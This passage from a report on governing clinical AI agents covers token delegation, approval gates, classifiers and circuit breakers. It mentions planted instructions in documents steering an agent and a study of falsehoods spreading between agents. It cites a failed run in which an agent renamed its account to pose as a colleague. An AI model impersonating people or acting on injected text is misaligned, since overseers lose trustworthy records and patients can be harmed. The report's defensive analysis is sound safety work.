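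OAuth allows authority to narrow at each handover but does not guarantee it. The clinic has to configure its server to refuse a helper's request for more authority than the potassium agent has.

The clinic may need to stop an agent before its token expires. If it discovers a fault at 06:03, it can disable the agent's identity and cancel Dr Osei's grant, after which the authorisation server issues no more tokens. But the existing token may keep working until 06:10 if the health record checks only its signature and expiry time. The record could instead check with the server on every call. Revocation would then take effect at once, but each call would be slower and none would work while the server was down. Revoking the agent's token does not automatically revoke the helper's, since Token Exchange creates no lasting link between them. Short lifetimes limit the damage either token can do after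 the clinic cancels access.

An ordinary token also works for anyone who holds a copy. Other OAuth extensions tie a token to the agent's secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

### Standards for agent identity

Most of these mechanisms are older than AI agents, and standards bodies are still working out how agents should use them. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, a newer version.

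A June 2025 revision of MCP requires tool servers that use this method to reject tokens meant for other servers, and forbids them to pass on the tokens they receive. A token for a message-drafting tool should therefore not give access to the health record. These rules limit where a token works, but a hospital still has to make sure that each token names both the agent and the physician.

In their draft, Booth and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly ask questions. Should an agent's identity be permanent, or last for one task? How can a log tie each action to the person who authorised it and reveal any tampering? How can anyone set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict? On permanence, Microsoft recommends a stable identity with time limits on its permissions, as in the potassium clinic.

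The draft proposes testing existing standards together, including SPIFFE and SCIM. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, so the agent could prove what it is without a stored password. SCIM automates creating and removing identities across systems, so if Dr Osei resigned, a change in the staff directory could start removing her agents' access elsewhere.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a November conference session. NIST staff have also begun publishing advice, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The NIST centre in charge has released a summary of the comments and plans a demonstration project, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity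 and Authorization* page still lists the draft project description as a future step. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) Hospitals that buy agents now can use OAuth and its extensions, but NIST has not finished a guide to applying them.

### The Ontario hospital case

On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met online for hepatology rounds, a discussion of patients with liver disease. A note-taking bot from Otter.ai joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. It then emailed 65 people a summary with access to the transcript. The physicians had discussed seven patients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatment.

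*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, traces the bot to a physician who had left in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed him from the invitation. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The tool found the invitation in his personal calendar and followed the link.

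Nobody had to break in, because the physician's invitation to rounds still worked 15 months after his job ended. He had been invited because of that job, but the invitation had no end date. It had caused no known harm in that time because, as Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, he had stopped attending rounds. His colleagues might also have noticed him if he had turned up. People often ignore access they no longer need, but an agent may use any access it has.

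The hospital spent months dealing with the breach. Fifty-three people on the list said they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The regulator said the hospital should have asked the company directly. Five of the seven patients received letters about the breach, and the other two had died.

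The hospital also set its firewall to block such tools on site, but this probably would not have stopped a bot joining from outside. Two of the regulator's recommendations address the cause more directly: hosts should admit each participant manually, and the hospital should check that departing staff immediately lose all access, including calendar invitations.

An agent identity system would have had trouble with this bot because the hospital did not know it existed. NIST's project will not help at first either, because Booth and colleagues are leaving outside agents from untrusted sources until later. An invitation that expired every three months unless the organiser renewed it would have helped more.

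Dr Osei's standing grant is a similar weak point at the potassium clinic. Ten-minute tokens give little protection if the agent can keep renewing them after she leaves. The clinic should cancel the grant on her last day, and also make it expire every few months in case somebody forgets to cancel it.

### The Imprivata survey

The Ontario hospital had never approved Otter.ai, and unapproved AI seems to be common in American health care too. Imprivata commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Imprivata sells identity software, including a product that gives agents managed identities and short-lived tokens.

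In *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, Pennic (2026) reports that 72% of respondents said AI tools or agents go into use at their organisations without formal IT approval at least occasionally. That figure includes tools that are not agents, and organisations where this happens rarely. For agents specifically, 28% already had them in live use and 44% were running pilots or trials. Some of the difference between that 28% and the 3% in Microsoft's December 2025 survey may be growth, but the surveys asked different people.

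Still, 86% of the leaders surveyed thought they could fully control what their agents do, although only 17% thought their existing identity systems would suffice without changes. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 48% thought their approach was mostly sufficient but needed adapting. About 20% wanted dedicated agent identities within existing systems, and 12% wanted a new class of identity with its own controls.

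Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, reports that the agents run under "delegated clinical identity" at 35% of the organisations, under service accounts alone at 16%, and under a mixture of the two at 46%. The title may overstate this, because "delegated clinical identity" could mean either a borrowed login or a token that names both the agent and the clinician. We therefore can't tell from these percentages how many of the organisations could distinguish an agent's actions from a clinician's in a log.

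Brinsa also points out that the survey's methods page omits how the firm recruited respondents, how many declined and what the questions were. Imprivata benefits if hospitals believe they have an identity problem, so the 72% should be read more as a sign that staff often bypass approval than as a national estimate. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, recommends credentials that let an agent do a task only for a specified time (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). The advice is sound regardless of the company's commercial interest, but a hospital first needs a list of its agents, because it can issue such credentials only to agents it knows about.

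### What a valid login does not show

An agent with its own identity, a current token and the right scope can still do the wrong thing. In the earlier example of the spoiled blood sample, the agent's credentials would all have been valid when it acted on a false reading. If text planted in a letter caused the agent to order an unnecessary potassium test, the log would record "potassium-agent, acting for Dr Osei", just as it would for a necessary one. Her name would show only that she had given the agent the authority to place the order, not that she had seen it.

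Surapani and colleagues propose checking where the information behind an action came from, as well as who delegated the authority for the action. The potassium clinic would then record which results and documents the agent read before each order. An investigator could use that record to find the planted letter, which they could not do from the agent's identity alone.

Hospitals have had the same difficulty with human staff. In another case before the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, a clerk admitted to viewing patient records without authorisation. The hospital could not identify any unauthorised access in its audit results, and later suggested that the clerk's access might have been appropriate. The logs evidently did not contain enough about the reason for each view to establish whether it was authorised.

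A token can tie each of an agent's requests to one patient and one task, which could make agents easier to audit. But somebody still has to look at the result and the patient's history to judge whether a test ordered for the right patient during the right task made sense.

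## Requiring human approval for consequential actions

An approval gate makes an action wait until a person accepts it. The potassium clinic's policy already requires a nurse's approval before the software orders a second test within 24 hours. If the clinic also gives its agent a tool for proposing dose changes, it has to decide which proposals a clinician should see before they take effect, and find out whether the clinician would notice a bad one.

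### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

Hospitals mostly control access according to how sensitive the data is. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that the danger of an agent depends more on whether its actions are reversible, whether they touch a live record, and how far the effects spread before a person sees them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, also treats reversibility as a risk factor and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The clinic might sort its agent's actions like this:

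| Proposed action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the clinic undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order one repeat test | A needless blood draw | Yes, until someone takes the blood | Automatic |
| Send an approved template | Confusion or delay | No, but a nurse can send a correction | Automatic |
| Send a message in the agent's own words | False reassurance | No, and the patient may already have acted on it | Nurse approves first |
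| Change the dose of a blood pressure drug | Too much or too little of the drug | In the record, yes; in the patient, only partly | Physician approves first |
| Delete a laboratory result | Later clinicians lose evidence | Perhaps not | Forbidden |

The clinic should judge whether an action is reversible by its effect on the patient. A physician can restore a prescription in seconds, but that does not undo two days of missed half-doses. The forbidden category is useful because people approve things by mistake. If nobody at the clinic would ever knowingly approve an action, there is no reason to ask anyone to approve it.

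Uncertainty can move an action into a stricter category. If the laboratory suspects that blood cells burst in the tube, the gate could alert a physician and block any dose change until the repeat result arrives. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) suggests that agents flag conflicting or unreliable findings for a clinician, and that a person consent to every dose adjustment. But an agent that has misread a chart may express little uncertainty, so the gate should also use facts it can check without the model, such as the laboratory's quality warning, the age of the result or a missing kidney test.

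### Approval, monitoring and review

A clinician can approve an agent's action beforehand, monitor the agent as it works, or review the result later. Approval can prevent harm, but it makes every patient wait. Monitoring helps only if the clinician can react before harm occurs, which is realistic for a long conversation but not for a dose change that takes a second. Later review cannot prevent the first mistake, but it can reveal a pattern that nobody would see in a single case.

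Some services combine several forms of human oversight. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes Mo, a medical chat agent from the company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, can edit replies or take over the conversation, and reviews all of it at the end.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

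| Level | User's role | In the potassium clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The physician runs the follow-up and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of past results |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the physician can edit or take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the physician for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, except when it needs a sign-off or meets a problem it cannot solve |
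| 5 | Observer | The physician can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene |

The level is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits work with many lower-stakes decisions and level 1 suits high-stakes expert work. This is awkward for hospitals, because a physician who signs off on an agent's dose changes is a level 4 approver in high-stakes work. They also ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, but don't answer the question. The clinic can use different levels for different actions, for example by letting the agent order repeat tests on its own while a physician works out dose changes with it.

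Level numbers mean little unless the scale is named. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale in which level A2 requires approval for every consequential action, and level A4 lets an agent act alone and delegate to other agents.

### Where the 93% figure comes from

People who doubt that approval works often mention that users of Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software, approved 93% of its requests. Parkinson and colleagues, for example, attribute the figure to "one vendor". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the figure in passing, without the number of users or the period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%.

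Neither percentage proves that users were careless. If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them is better evidence of how carefully they review, though people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the tester received a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

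The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. People who click quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner, which would explain some of the decline. Anthropic also ran the study to support replacing the prompts. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

By June 2026, 62% of users had already either used a mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, another Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change from approving actions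 to monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how small the rise in interruptions was.

### What replaced the prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions no longer wait for a person:

1. Actions that only read or search files run automatically.
2. Edits inside the user's project also run automatically, because version control lets the user review and reverse them.
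3. A classifier, which is a second model, checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier toward approving an action, and tool results, which may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

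In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. A clinical version could make the same mistake, for example by treating a physician's request to "sort out the potassium" as permission to stop a heart drug. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

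### Medication alerts and automation bias

Clinicians have professional training and often risk losing a licence, so they may check more carefully than paid software testers. But prescribers overrode 52.6% of the 157,483 alerts analysed in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014). The researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about kidney function, which matter a great deal when a patient's potassium is high. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) attributes alert fatigue partly to fixed thresholds that ignore the patient's circumstances.

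The easy response to an agent's proposal is to agree. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

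Physicians did better in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), which examined how AI recommendations changed their plans in 200 written scenarios. The plans moved to a higher quality tier in 25.5% of scenarios and to a lower one in 3.0%. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0%, and often took only the useful parts of the advice. These results are encouraging, although revising a plan differs from approving a finished order. Having their own plans to compare with the AI's may have made the physicians more critical.

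Careful checking also takes time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of reports for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only about 8% of the content, but saved no time overall because they still had to verify everything. A study of three physicians is weak evidence about physicians in general, but it suggests that a hospital should be suspicious if approvals become very fast, because reviewers may no longer be checking carefully.

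### The guardrailed AMIE study

Vedadi and colleagues tested physician approval in a simulated clinic, using a version of AMIE, Google's medical conversation system. AMIE interviewed patients by text but was not supposed to give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation for that particular patient. A second agent checked each reply for such advice and could revise it up to three times. After the interview, AMIE wrote a clinical note and drafted a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. An overseeing physician could edit both and send the message, or arrange a follow-up consultation instead.

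Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The human groups had to follow the same rule against giving advice. The overseeing physicians did not know whether AMIE or a person had conducted each interview. Other physicians rated the results.

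| Result | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

(The 93.3% is unrelated to Claude Code's 93%.) Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

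AMIE's results were good, but the physicians' edits did not reliably improve them. Edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. The raters thought the overseer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. But overseers did correct details that AMIE had made up, and follow-up plans tended to improve. Some of the disagreement may have been about style, such as how long a note should be.

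Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not a fair test of clinicians' usual work. The clinicians had no training in withholding advice, which physicians in particular rarely have to do. The overseers had no training in the review task either, and could not contact the patient. The patients were actors, and Google's parent company funded the study. The biggest gap for a hospital considering approval gates is that the researchers did not plant dangerous errors, so the study cannot show how often a physician would catch one.

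Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) later tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE interviewed 100 adults before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version told patients about possible diagnoses without waiting for a physician's approval. Instead, a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger. Afterward, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

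The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, though this result is still statistically compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. They made a clarification or correction in three conversations, including one in which AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The study had no comparison group. Supervision also took a physician's full attention for each chat. The clinicians who later saw the patients received a transcript and summary, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to read either.

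Included Health, an American virtual care company, has also announced a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care. A trial like that could compare outcomes with and without an AI system, or under different forms of oversight if its designers assigned patients to each form.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent in a larger clinic proposes 200 actions a day, 2% of them are wrong, and one reviewer catches 60% of the errors. These are invented numbers. The number of wrong actions that get through is:

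actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 200 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 1.6 a day

Over 250 working days, that adds up to 400 wrong actions that a reviewer has approved and may be blamed for. At two minutes each, the 200 reviews would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, so a busy clinician would be tempted to spend much less time on them.

The catch rate will probably change with the work:

| Situation | Wrong actions proposed a day | Catch rate | Wrong actions that pass |
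|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| The reviewer has half the time | 4 | 30% | 2.8 |
| The agent proposes 400 actions | 8 | 40% | 4.8 |
| A better agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, and the reviewer stays alert | 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| The same better agent, but the reviewer relaxes | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |

In the last case, the agent makes a quarter as many errors, but the number that reach patients falls only by half. When one proposal in 200 is wrong, a reviewer has little reason to expect an error in the next one. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) draw on vigilance research to argue that having clinicians review every output fails at scale and may reduce safety. Safety could fall if designers relaxed other protections because they believed a person was checking everything.

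The clinic can measure its own catch rate by mixing a few deliberately wrong proposals into the queue, if the software can never carry them out. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Those figures are useful but easy to misread, because a reviewer who rejects 2% of proposals might be catching every error, or might be rejecting good proposals and approving the bad ones.

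### Fewer and better-informed approvals

Suppose 40 of the 200 daily actions are consequential, such as dose changes, and the rest are routine. The error rate is 2% in both groups. If the reviewer checks only the consequential actions and has time to catch 90% of the errors in them, the daily results change like this:

| Approach | Consequential errors that pass | Routine errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
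| Review all 200, catching 60% | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Review only the 40, catching 90% | 0.08 | 3.20 |

Consequential errors fall by three quarters, but the total number of errors roughly doubles. This is a good trade-off if a routine error means an extra blood draw, but a bad one if the clinic has misclassified its actions and some "routine" errors are serious.

Requiring fewer approvals also gives the reviewer more time to check the evidence for each one. For a dose change, the screen should show the current and proposed doses, recent potassium and kidney results, and any warning about the sample. This information should come directly from the record, because an agent that misread the chart would repeat its mistake in a summary. At least for the riskiest changes, the physician could record a preferred action before seeing the agent's proposal. After approval, the gate should carry out only the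 change the physician saw, and require new approval if the dose changes or a new result arrives.

Parkinson and colleagues propose another way to reduce interruptions. An agent would start with a small set of permissions and could borrow more within limits set by its owner. Each loan would draw on a budget that refills over time, with powerful permissions and repeated requests using more of the budget. Some combinations of permissions would remain forbidden. When the budget ran out, the owner would receive one combined request instead of many small ones. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would plan well under this system.

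Actions that no longer need approval require other protection. Claude Code has the classifier and version control, but a clinic can't restore a patient to an earlier state, so it should let fewer kinds of action run automatically than a software company would. The potassium clinic's routine actions would still have to pass its policy gate, with the fixed templates and the limit on repeat tests. After more than 350,000 conversations with an AI coaching tool that patients used between therapy sessions, Scult and colleagues reached a similar combination of preventive design, real-time monitoring and continuing evaluation by clinicians, whose findings led to changes in the tool. Most of these researchers work for the company that deployed it, and coaching conversations carry different risks from prescriptions.

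Reviewing even a small sample of actions afterwards can help. If a nurse checked 20 of the 160 routine actions at the end of each day and recognised every error, the sample would include at least one wrong action about one day in three. That would probably reveal a common fault within a week. To catch a rare fault, the clinic would still depend on its other protections, or on a patient calling to question something like a repeat blood test.

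## Keeping a fault from spreading

Reviewing past actions can reveal a recurring fault, but by then it may have affected many patients. Containment means limiting how far the effects of a fault can spread, even before anyone has found it. Engineers usually do this with a series of barriers, so that one can stop what another lets through.

Suppose the potassium clinic now lets its agent propose replacement potassium when a patient's level is low, using the dosing rule from *MedAgentBench*. Overnight, an update to the tool that reads laboratory results makes it return the oldest result first. The agent then handles a patient whose potassium was 5.8 yesterday, but it reads a value of 3.2 from eight months ago. It proposes 30 milliequivalents of potassium for someone who already has too much. It will repeat the mistake for every patient whose oldest result is low.

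A physician still has to approve each order, but may not notice the date. The other barriers have these effects:

| Barrier | What it limits or checks | Effect on this order |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Files and programs the agent can reach | None, because the agent uses a permitted tool |
| Network restrictions | Addresses the agent can contact | None, because the ordering system is an approved address |
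| Argument check | Format and range of the values | None, because 30 is an ordinary dose |
| Precondition check | Facts that must be true beforehand | Stops it, if the check reads the laboratory's own system |
| Simulation | The action's effect on a copy or model | May stop it, if the pharmacy software finds a conflicting drug |
| Rate and spending limits | How much the agent can do in a given time | Limits how many patients receive such orders |
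| Outcome check | What happened afterwards | Finds the order correctly recorded, but a later blood test may reveal the harm |

Isolation and network restrictions are more useful against an agent that does something unexpected, such as running code that alters other programs. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes giving each tool its own restricted environment, or sandbox. The hospital agent in its example can connect only to approved medical databases. Neither measure can detect a bad order sent through the normal ordering tool.

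An argument check would catch a misplaced decimal point that turned 30 into 300. Only the precondition check, which tests whether the patient's latest potassium is low, addresses the actual mistake. But if it reads the value from the faulty results tool, it will also get 3.2 and let the order through.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that manages overheating vehicles. Before the agent reduces a vehicle's power, other software checks the command and tries it on a digital twin, a computer model of the vehicle. If a check fails, the agent takes no action and alerts a person. Patients are harder to simulate than machines, so the clinic has no equally good model, but it can run a proposed order through its pharmacy software on a copy of the patient's record.

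Rate limits work without recognising the fault at all. The largest possible number of wrong orders is:

hourly limit × hours until someone stops the agent

If an agent is limited to five orders an hour, a fault that lasts two hours can affect at most ten patients. A spending limit stops an agent that is stuck in a loop and running up model charges. But a low limit also delays correct orders, so the clinic needs someone to handle orders that exceed it.

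### Propose, verify, act, verify

Some of these barriers come before the action and some after it. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, arranges them in a pattern called propose, verify, act, verify. Applied to the potassium clinic, it would look like this:

1. **Propose.** The agent writes down the patient, drug, dose and laboratory result it is relying on.
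2. **Verify.** A precondition verifier compares the proposal with a "contract", a written specification of what must be true before and after the operation. It reads the latest result from the laboratory's system.
3. **Act.** If the proposal passes and the physician approves it, the agent calls the ordering tool through the policy gate.
4. **Verify.** A postcondition verifier reads the record back. It confirms that there is exactly one new order and that it matches the approved proposal, or alerts a person.

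An orchestrator runs the sequence and makes sure that no step is skipped. Neither the orchestrator nor the agent may verify its own work. Each verifier handles one contract, so a compromised verifier affects only one kind of operation.

ElBendary separates structural checks from semantic ones. Ordinary software can check a patient number, a date or a required field, and will give the same answer every time. For semantic checks, such as whether a message is misleading, ElBendary would use a model or classifier that can raise an alert but is not allowed to approve the action. The design also depends on complete contracts and on logs that the agents cannot alter.

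ElBendary, Nowaczyk, and Khan and colleagues have proposed these designs but have not measured how many errors the designs stop. ElBendary works through an example on paper, the screening of job applications, and calls for testing with prototypes.

Logs of failed agents give some reason to check outcomes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. An outcome check could have found both the wrong recipient and the renamed account.

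Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A separate checker that read this unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of all runs, and rechecking facts against the outside system could have caught it in 43%.

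The last two figures are judgements about what might have helped, as the researchers did not rerun the tasks with the checks in place. Claude, an AI model, did the annotation, and the researchers have not yet compared its labels with those of several human annotators. The tasks were mostly answering questions and programming, and almost none changed an outside system, so the percentages may not apply to clinical work.

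The logs also contained a failure caused by the model provider's content filter rather than the agents. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, the filter blocked a request and crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. An outcome check should therefore confirm both that the agent finished its work and that the result has the right format.

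### The circuit breaker

A rate limit lets a faulty agent keep working slowly. A circuit breaker suspends an agent or a tool after a set number of failures. As in electrical wiring, "closed" means that the connection works and "open" means that nothing gets through. The clinic could put this one on its tool for ordering potassium, with thresholds that are only examples:

| State | What the software does | When it changes state |
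|---|---|---|
| Closed | Allows orders and counts failures | Opens after 3 failures in the last 20 orders, or 1 order for the wrong patient |
| Open | Blocks orders and sends the cases to a nurse | Moves to trial after at least 30 minutes, once a person has recorded a likely cause and fix |
| Trial | Allows one order at a time and waits for its outcome check | Closes after 5 successes in a row, or opens again after 1 failure |

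A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a fault. If 1% of orders normally fail and the failures are independent, a given set of 20 orders has about a 0.1% chance of containing three or more failures. If a fault raises the failure rate to 30%, that chance is about 96%. A threshold of one failure would react faster, but it would suspend the tool in about 18% of sets of 20 even without a fault.

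A timer alone suits a temporary problem, such as a lost connection. Waiting will not fix a tool that sorts results in the wrong order, so a person should look for the cause before the trial begins. The first trial orders could use a fictional patient with known results in a test copy of the record, so that a failed trial harms nobody.

The clinic should set the breaker to suspend everything that depends on the faulty results tool. If the breaker suspends only potassium orders, the agent may still use that tool to choose messages for patients.

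The breaker can count only failures that some check has detected. The wrong order for the patient with a potassium of 5.8 would count as a success if the outcome check tested only whether the record contained the order. An agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs that Wang and colleagues analysed. Agents often responded by changing the next step but keeping the false assumption that had caused the problem, and no response fully removed the error.

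### How errors pass between agents

A rate limit or breaker on one tool also does not stop false information that has already left the tool. Suppose the potassium agent writes "low potassium, replacement proposed" in the chart. A kidney agent reads the note and includes it in a care plan, and a third agent uses the plan to draft a message to the patient. If the potassium agent keeps memory between tasks, it may also read its own conclusion the next day. By then, several documents repeat the error and appear to confirm one another, although they all come from the same misread result.

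According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent that receives flawed work typically accepts it without the sanity check a human colleague might make. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far one false statement could spread in six software frameworks for groups of agents. They planted an outdated notice about moving a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted the agents that relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even in some groups that included a reviewer. An ordinary mistake might spread less than this planted one, because agents may trust their own instructions more than a message from another agent.

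How far a falsehood spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central coordinating agent, a falsehood planted in the coordinator reached all the agents. When it was planted in one of the workers, it reached an average of 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues also give a simple condition for early spread. If each agent reads messages from k others, the error tends to grow when:

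β × k > δ

β is the chance that one message passes the error on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it during a round. If each agent reads three others and β is 10%, δ would have to exceed 30% to stop the number of affected agents from growing. In the models that best fitted the experiments, β ranged from 37% to 92% and δ was at most 2.5%, so agents rarely dropped the error once they had adopted it.

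Sharing an input among agents is especially risky. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted factual errors into question-answering tasks for groups of agents arranged in six structures. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The potassium clinic's faulty results tool is a shared input, so adding agents that read from it would provide little protection.

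*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that, when some members were unreliable, groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional software agents across several network structures. This finding is a reason not to assume that language models make every group more fragile, but it does not show that they correct errors well enough for use in a clinic.

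Filtering the messages between agents can keep a fault from spreading. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims the system has already confirmed. It passes on claims that match and returns those that contradict confirmed claims to the sender. Depending on its settings, it checks uncertain claims against outside evidence or labels them as unverified. After a set number of failed corrections, it removes the contradicted claim so that the exchange doesn't continue indefinitely. In tests with planted falsehoods, the filter kept the falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

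The clinic could use a simpler version. Each agent's note would link to the laboratory result behind it, and other agents would have to read that result before acting. The chart would also list agents' conclusions separately from measured values. Correcting errors early also saves work. In one framework, errors corrected at step 2 had affected an average of 1.0 rounds of work, compared with 3.9 rounds for errors corrected at step 6.

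### Why a second checker may help less than expected

Adding another model to check the agent's work seems like an easy improvement. If each of two checks misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time. But two models may find the same errors difficult. If each check misses a share p of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

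P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the result for independent checks. The second is the covariance, the increase that comes from both checks tending to miss the same errors. If each check misses 10% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second check still catches almost half of the errors the first misses, but more than five times as many get through as with independent checks.

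| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | Second check misses, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

Real models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about the meaning of short texts to nine models from seven model families. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as:

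n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For nine models, this comes to about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Many of the questions also divided human readers, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may have been reasonable interpretations.

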